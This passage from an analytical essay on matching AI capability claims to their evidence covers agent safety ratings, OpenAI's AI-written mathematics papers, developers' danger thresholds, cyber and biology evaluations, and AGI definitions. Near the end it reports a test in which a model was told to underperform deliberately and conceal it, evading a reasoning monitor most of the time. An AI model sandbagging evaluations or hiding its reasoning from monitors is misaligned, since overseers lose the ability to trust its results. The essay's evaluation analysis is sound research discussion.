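- **Demonstration:** It gets at most two stripes unless the main safety behaviours have appeared in actual runs. The developer's own runs allow up to four stripes, and a rerunnable suite or the assessor's tests allow six. The seventh requires independent testing.

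For example, a score of 51 is worth four stripes, but an agent with that score gets two if the evidence for its safety behaviours comes only from reading the code. Strong results elsewhere cannot make up for not having demonstrated those behaviours.

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got a range because the language models judging them had not seen all the files they needed. When new judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of files also changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance.

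Naik and colleagues call their scoring rules provisional. They chose the weights, credits and gate thresholds by judgement, have not calibrated them against real failures, and changed the rules after seeing results for these same agents. Relaxing the safety gate from 2 to 1 would change 13 of the 30 levels. They have proposed a validation study, and they regard any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures as unsupported until that study is complete. Separating ratings from evidence seems sound even if the numbers change, and it has a precedent in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products. Its assurance levels rise with the rigour of an evaluation, independently of the security functions a product claims.

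### Should wording depend on what outsiders can see?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its checklist covers the test's relevance and construction, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A full report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, gives falsification conditions for its conclusions, and notes whether the developer preregistered them. It also includes predictions about near-term performance and any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

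Instead of publishing sensitive details, the developer can publish a statement from an independent body that has seen them. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a badly designed test could meet the standard, although the full report should make the flaws easier to spot.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the strength of a claim to how much of its evidence others can check. The proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that present a highly capable model as safe enough or below a danger threshold. If the authors publish everything needed to rerun the test, the claim gets full ordinary support. If they can show the material only to a confidential panel or approved auditors, it gets "strong but qualified" support. If they can't show it to anyone,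 the claim can appear only as context and cannot justify a release.

In a hypothetical example, a company reports that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. It also claims that the model stays below a danger threshold, and a confidential panel examines the prompts used to support that claim. Finally, it states that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents, but this statement has no such check, so it serves only as background. The company must also report the test conditions and remaining uncertainty for each claim.

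Hidden evidence may still be good evidence, and a company can rely on it for its own decisions. But readers who cannot examine the evidence, and have no trustworthy reviewer who did, know only that the company reports a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that strict rules will drive companies to publish elsewhere. They reply that peer review gives a claim legitimacy, and that companies wanting this legitimacy should accept the standard that goes with it. This may not persuade a company that can reach regulators and customers through its own website. Reviewers could also be too close to the companies, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms and a ban on reviewing recent collaborators. They suggest starting the confidential reviews with at most five papers a year.

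*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* applies similar reasoning to decisions about people. Before an institution relies on a claim, it has to write a "Validity Case", which sets out the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses they permit. What follows depends on what the assessor finds:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution has to reformulate or withdraw it.
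- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution has to get more, narrow the use or hold off.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use is allowed, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution has to stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

Suppose an employer's model accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer would have to drop the word "diligence", because people also leave over bad working conditions. The employer also could not use the score to reject applicants automatically, because the model was tested only on people already hired. The evidence might still support a narrower claim about retention.

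The Validity Case requires the limits on a claim to appear in the software and in staff procedures, because rewording a technical document is not enough if managers' screens still show "low diligence". The paper describes it as a proposal whose effectiveness is untested, and warns that a completed template alone gives no assurance.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Wording can make a claim false even when the result behind it is useful. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the maintainer of a list of such problems had missed, so "found published solutions" would have been accurate.

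A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the evidence for the results falls into three kinds.

The strongest evidence is a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. If the main results correspond to the 372 groups, that is about 156. Anyone can rerun the check, so it matters little that OpenAI ran it first. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem and that nobody had solved it before. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that formal checking does not replace independent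 assessment of a result's assumptions and significance. Until someone has made these checks, the defensible claim is that the model produced a proof of a particular formal statement and Lean accepted it.

The other results have proofs only in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may be wrong. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. These results are "proposed proofs". On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the sign error.

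Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others. Experts could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the unformalised results. If they checked 30 and found no serious error, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

Outside review is the least complete kind of check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. His forecast is informed, but it cannot replace reading the proofs. Some of the proofs are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math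 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians said the release includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. If only about 156 results are machine-checked, the claim of "hundreds" depends partly on proofs that still need checking.

Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November. That is mildly reassuring, though errors can easily go unnoticed for two months in manuscripts that few people have read.

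Even if every proof were correct, the claim "the model can solve open problems" would still need a success rate. International Business Times reports that about 4,000 problems were posed. If each of the 372 groups answers one of them, OpenAI published results for about 9%. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve too, which would help others see what kinds it can handle. OpenAI has not released the model or the prompts, so outsiders can check the proofs but cannot repeat the experiment.

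OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The August release therefore gives better evidence than the later one that a typical result is correct, but worse evidence of the model's success rate.

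### From more code to more software in use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, shows how one body of evidence can support claims of very different strength. It combines developers' public activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. It uses a matched event study, which compares people before and after they adopt something with similar people over the same period.

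Code changes rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by the full 180% with autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They explain the drop by human bottlenecks. A developer still has to decide what to build, for example, and somebody has to review it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. A simplified production formula illustrates how strong this limit is. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, both starting at 1, with equal weights (an assumption made for the illustration):

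output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI effort (A) rises by 180% to 2.8 and H does not change, output rises by about 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

A large sample of real work provides good support for the claim that developers who adopted these tools made many more code changes. The claim that the tools caused the whole increase is riskier, because developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Under GRADE's rules, this observational evidence would start at low certainty. A near-tripling of code changes might justify a higher rating, but a 30% increase in releases would not. Under those rules, the wording would be that the tools "probably" increase coding activity and "may" increase releases.

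"AI makes software development 180% more productive" goes beyond the evidence, because the figure measures code changes and people mostly want working software. "AI has not produced any useful software" would also go too far, because app marketplaces leave out the programs that companies write for themselves. People also have limited time for apps, however many there are, and a new app may take time to find users. The paper concludes that large gains on tasks have so far "translated only partially" into software that people use.

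### Matching the words to the evidence

The following table combines these scales and proposals. No standards body has issued it, and its figures describe a hypothetical bug-fixing system.

| Evidence | What has improved | Defensible wording |
|---|---|---|
| One success that somebody has inspected | – | It fixed this bug once. |
| Many attempts at a few chosen tasks | Repetition | It fixed these ten bugs in 95% of attempts. |
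| A sound test on a representative sample, known only from the developer's report | Breadth | Its developer reports that it fixed 190 of 200 sampled bugs. |
| The same test, published in full and rerun by outsiders with the same result | Independence and openness | In this harness, it fixes about 95% of such bugs (95% interval: 91% to 97%). |
| A trial in real work | Realism | At this company, from March to May, maintainers accepted 93% of its fixes. |
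| Similar results at several companies, as earlier tests had predicted, with continued monitoring | Predictive success | This version reliably fixes such bugs in use, and maintainers accept at least 90% of its fixes. |

Evidence often skips a row. For example, a company may have run a realistic trial that no outsider has seen, in which case the claim must keep the words "the company reports". In general, a claim should be worded only as strongly as the weakest dimension it depends on allows. Averaging the dimensions would let 10,000 repetitions make up for a complete lack of realism. AgentStripes uses gates for the same reason, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns against averaging away a serious weakness in a single risk score.

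Which dimensions matter depends on the claim. "It fixed this bug once" does not need a broad sample, and a machine-checked proof does not need testing in a realistic workplace. A claimant who uses the bottom row needs all six dimensions.

### Can mature evidence still mislead?

Evidence can meet the standard in the bottom row of the table and still not measure the capability claimed. Many organisations had run SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of bugs from real projects, but its tests rejected some correct fixes. More runs of the same tests would have made the scores more precise but not more valid. AgentStripes may have a similar problem. Agents scored higher when the judges had been able to assess more of their capabilities (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect), so the score may partly reflect how much evidence the judges saw.

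Defenders of such scales can reply that construct validity is a separate question, which an assessor has to settle before grading anything. The Validity Case follows this order and requires a claim without a defensible meaning to be reformulated or withdrawn, however much evidence there is. I think this reply is right, but it works only if the assessor checks construct validity. A table of wording has no row for "the test measures something else", and a busy reader may take a high level as proof that somebody has checked.

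The other problem is that developers may replace a model before the evidence about it has matured. An AgentStripes result lapses with every new release, and assessors have to repeat any result older than a year before reusing it. The Validity Case similarly requires an institution to name the changes that would call for fresh validation, such as a new model or a different group of patients. Applied strictly, these rules could leave the newest systems permanently in the upper rows.

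Some evidence about an old version of a model still applies to a new one. Testers can reuse their checks of the grader and their measurements of how well professionals do. If the new version usually does better than the old one on related tests, it can probably still do what the old one did, although a change in training or safeguards may prevent it. Evidence that the old version could not do a task is a much poorer guide to what the new one can do.

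Testers can also rerun part of the original test. If the new version fixes 47 of 50 sampled bugs, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 98%. The claimant can then say that the new version fixes most such bugs in this harness. They need a larger test before repeating "at least 90%" and new evidence from real work before adding "in use".

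## How do developers decide that a model has a dangerous capability?

Evidence about a new model takes time to gather, and a developer that suspects a dangerous ability has to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have critical hacking abilities. To prepare for such decisions, the largest developers have published capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an announcement from February 2026, describes the idea as an if-then commitment. The company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, and the statement that a model has exceeded that level is a capability claim.

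### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its thresholds in a table beside the safeguards each one requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

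| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | "Indicative" scores on four tests |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Indicative scores on four other tests |
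| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | None |
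| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon | None |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal alert levels |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal alert levels |

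Several of these descriptions depend on words of degree, such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many", so two people could agree about everything a model did in testing and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Other parts are more precise. OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds little because rival chatbots already give the same help. Anthropic also specifies that the scarce specialists number in the hundreds or so, and that the weapons could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

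Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so the statement "this model has crossed none of Anthropic's cyber thresholds" would be true of any model, however good it was at hacking.

The companies judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that oversees it asks for one, or if a model crosses a separate threshold for automated AI research and the company also withholds important parts of its risk report. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal bodies.

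Developers also change their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August. The April 2025 definitions were still in use on 27 October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on the release of another model. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording, which is about replacing a world-leading specialist, is more specific but also seems harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a good deal without replacing a specialist of that kind. A developer that changes a threshold while its models are getting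 close to it could report the verdict under both wordings.

None of the three companies has publicly specified a test result that would oblige it to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic planned to fix its tests in advance but dropped the plan in 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons to let a developer add tests, but weaker reasons for having no fixed test, because a company could commit to treating certain results as sufficient and still act on other evidence.

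### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers can use tests to rule a dangerous capability out or in. Failing a rule-out test is evidence of safety because any dangerous model should manage the task. A rule-in test uses a task so close to the real harm that a harmless model would almost never manage it, so success is evidence of danger.

Passing a rule-out test or failing a rule-in test shows very little. Suppose the testers initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 50%. With invented pass rates, their estimate would change as follows.

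| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| Rule-in | 40% | 1% | 98% | 38% |

Written questions about laboratory work are mostly useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. Somebody who cannot say why an experiment failed will probably not complete a harder one, but plenty of people who can answer such questions could not build a weapon. An early-2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on this kind of evidence, allowing a release under ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds.

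Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold to leave a margin. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the threshold. Any finding that a model has not crossed a threshold also depends on whether the testers drew out its full capabilities, which is the problem of elicitation.

As models improve, they pass the rule-out tests, and the developer can no longer show that they are safe. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, this is usually the reason. To learn more, the developer needs rule-in tests, which are much easier to arrange for hacking than for biology. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, but they cannot ask a novice to make a biological weapon.

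The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, has published guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers use three broad types of assessment: automated tests, experts probing the model, and controlled studies of people using it. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but their tasks are usually very different from those needed to cause real harm. Experts can investigate unexpected results, but their findings are harder to reproduce. Only controlled studies measure how much a model helps its users, and they may take months.

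### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A version of the model saved later in its training completed it in 6 of 10.

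One sound success would have been enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete this simulated attack, and there were three. These successes are very unlikely to be luck, because the attack requires a long chain of dependent steps.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By Wilson's method, the 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 11% to 60%, so the model might succeed in about one attempt in nine or in more than half of them. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 31% to 83%.

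The results also don't establish that the later checkpoint is better. If both versions had the same success rate, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. To detect a real rise from 30% to 60% with reasonable confidence, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version. A developer may have other reasons to expect improvement, such as results on other tests.

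Uncertainty about the success rate matters less when judging danger than it would to a customer, because an attacker can keep trying. Even if the rate is 11%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

No staff defended the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The result therefore supports a claim about small, weakly defended networks, but it does not meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires hardened targets (systems deliberately made difficult to attack).

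### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's statements about Astra became more definite in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days that showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, but it published no scores. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

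"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence rather than the model. An outsider could infer from the phrase that OpenAI no longer trusted the kind of denial it had made earlier, but not how likely it thought the danger was. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

The wording changed on 1 September. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stated that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and it gave three kinds of evidence:

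- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- On an internal version with 20 flaws that became public more recently, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Working under the supervision of OpenAI's experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

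The perfect score is the weakest of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, explains that Astra had five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and received full credit if any one succeeded completely. Contamination may also have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that. The internal version with newer flaws was a sensible response.

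The expert-led assessment is much closer to a rule-in test. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

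Irregular, a cybersecurity company, supplied outside evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the challenges are independent, the 95% intervals for the success rates are 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol. They don't overlap, so this improvement is well supported, unlike the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws.

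However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. Still, the finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's report of successful attacks on hardened software. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened", a word OpenAI's definition doesn't explain.

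The evidence supports well the claim that Astra can find unknown flaws in some widely used, well-protected software and exploit them with almost no human help. It is less certain that Astra can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the definition requires. OpenAI's own assessment describes two such targets without naming them, and nobody has said how many would count as "many". OpenAI's public summary also uses slightly weaker terms than the definition. It refers to "well-protected systems" and to work "without a person guiding each step", while the definition requires hardened critical systems and no human intervention.

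None of this makes the designation unreasonable. OpenAI worded it as a belief and published much more evidence than it had in August. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the names and technical details for now, because they could help attackers until the makers repair the flaws. Once the repairs are public, outsiders should be able to check what Astra found.

In late October, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra the same designation. Help Net Security reports that Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. At a lower price, a user can make more attempts for the same money, so a low success rate per attempt is less reassuring.

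### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

In biology, the closest thing to a test that can confirm a dangerous capability is a randomised trial with harmless materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the trial in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

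The main outcome was whether participants completed the whole workflow. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models did so, compared with five (6.6%) of the others.

With so few successes, the trial could miss a large effect. The ratio between the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 2.8, so the models might have cut novices' chances of success by more than three-quarters or almost tripled them. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

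The separate tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true effect has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right.

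An effect of 1, which would mean no difference, lies well inside that interval, but the interval also includes an effect of 2.5. The trial has therefore not shown whether the models help. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at least a little. That may be enough to justify precautions, but not to state uplift as a fact.

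A larger trial would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic's requires "significant" help, and neither company has said whether an effect known to be exactly 1.4 would qualify. A developer could resolve this by stating, before the next trial, the smallest effect it would count as crossing the threshold.

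The trial also tested only one part of the threat. Its participants did not have to choose a dangerous agent, obtain restricted materials or avoid being caught. Real attackers might also have a worse laboratory and more time than the participants did. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are a poor guide to how much Astra would help the same people.

### Astra's biology results

For Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on written tests. Four of them are relevant to the High threshold, and each has an indicative score based on how well human experts do. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also reports an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success instead of a wrong answer.

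| Test | Questions | Indicative score | Astra | Astra, adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra was above the indicative score on three of the four tests. Its score on the third depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the adjusted score also counts its 16 refusals as successes, for a total of 54, or 90%. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which is sensible for a test meant to rule out danger. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that ran its own tests of Astra, leaves refusals out. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the indicative score.

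As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High. It said that laboratory studies might eventually change this decision, but did not say which result would change it. It also thinks that two of the four tests may be saturated.

These benchmark scores measure how well a model answers questions, while the novice trial measured what beginners achieved themselves after asking a model for advice. This difference may explain why the results appear to conflict. In the study of medical advice, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. A similar gap may exist in laboratory work, where a novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it properly and then carry out the advice. Newer models may also help novices more than those of mid-2025 did. Nobody can tell which explanation matters more without a trial of newer models.

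OpenAI used different tests to conclude that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology. These tests measure how well the model predicts biological results from unpublished data, on the theory that designing something new requires this skill. OpenAI also tested a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the table shows the better of the two results.

| Prediction task | Indicative score | Astra's best score |
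|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus package their genes | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria will mutate (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The first of the four tasks was also part of an older set. For the three new tasks, OpenAI set the indicative scores partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. On most of the tasks, the margins below the indicative scores look comfortable. How reassuring these margins are depends on how closely the tasks resemble designing a dangerous pathogen, and on whether a model that fell short on all four could still help an expert in another way.

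One test that OpenAI has retired shows how a low score can mislead. The test gave Astra five candidate proteins and asked which bind to a target, without saying that only one did. Astra scored 0%. Picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model interpreted the question more than what it knows about proteins. Some interim versions of Astra had inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one right answer.

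A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra failed deliberately. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. Astra did this only when instructed, and OpenAI has not reported that it held back in the biology tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour, which weakens any conclusion based on a low score.

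### Acting before the evidence is in

OpenAI's High label for Astra in biology rests on evidence that would not support the plain statement "Astra helps novices make biological weapons". The main argument for using the label anyway is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let F be the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and let L be the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

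p > F / (F + L)

If failing to act on a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as taking precautions with a safe one, the developer should act whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. At a probability of 2%, the developer should treat the model as dangerous even though it is almost certainly not.

Waiting for better evidence also takes time that developers may not have. The novice trial took a summer, and by the time its results came out the following year, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Hacking scores can rise within months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach the High level.

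Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. If a developer applied the strictest label to every model, the people who most need a model's help to find and repair flaws would have trouble getting it.

Another objection is that readers mistake precautionary labels for findings. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Five months later, Axios wrote that the model "did indeed rate 'high'". On 19 August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said in its headline that models had reached the threshold, when OpenAI had only said that Astra might have. OpenAI's designation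 two weeks later agreed with the headline, but no such evidence supported the headline when it appeared.

The summary of OpenAI's assessment drops the qualification, as journalists do. The biology section of the system card states that OpenAI is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution, but the summary states that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, in the same sentence as the Critical designation for hacking. A reader of the summary would think that the two verdicts rest on similar evidence. The hacking verdict is based on attacks that the model carried out, while OpenAI treated the model as High in biology because it scored too well on written tests to rule that level out.

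Mistaking a precautionary label for evidence of a dangerous capability can do harm. Policymakers may cite the label as proof that AI already gives novices the means to build weapons. If no harm follows for a few years, critics may cite the same label as proof that the tests overestimate risk. A label can also reduce a developer's incentive to find out whether the model has the capability, since the safeguards are already in place and an expensive trial might show only that they were unnecessary.

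A developer can apply the same safeguards without using the same word for two kinds of evidence. Defenders of precautionary labels can reply that a careful reader of the full document will find the qualification, and they are right that fear of misleading headlines is a poor reason to release a model with weaker safeguards. But a system card could keep the safeguards and report the evidence separately, much as medicine's GRADE system rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. For Astra's biology verdict, the card might read: "We apply our High safeguards to this model. It scored above our expert benchmark on three of four written tests. Laboratory studies have yet to establish whether it helps novices."

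## How well defined are claims about general intelligence and automated research?

OpenAI doesn't explain "hardened" in its definition of a critical hacking ability, but testers can at least see whether an attack on a web browser works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a vaguer term. It usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, but people disagree about which abilities count and how good the system has to be at them.

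### What would an observer check?

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities and adapt human tests to measure ten of them, including mathematics, working memory and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score, and a system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell.

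The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, compares AI with good professionals instead of educated adults. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AGI, each with its own list of tests that a single system must pass.

| Definition | What an observer would check |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on adapted human tests of ten mental abilities |
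| Forecasting Research Institute | Better work than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | A text-based Turing test, 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, a score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam, and exploring every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play |
| Metaculus, "general" | A two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assembling a model car from instructions, an average of 90% on a broad exam, and 90% on interview-level programming problems |

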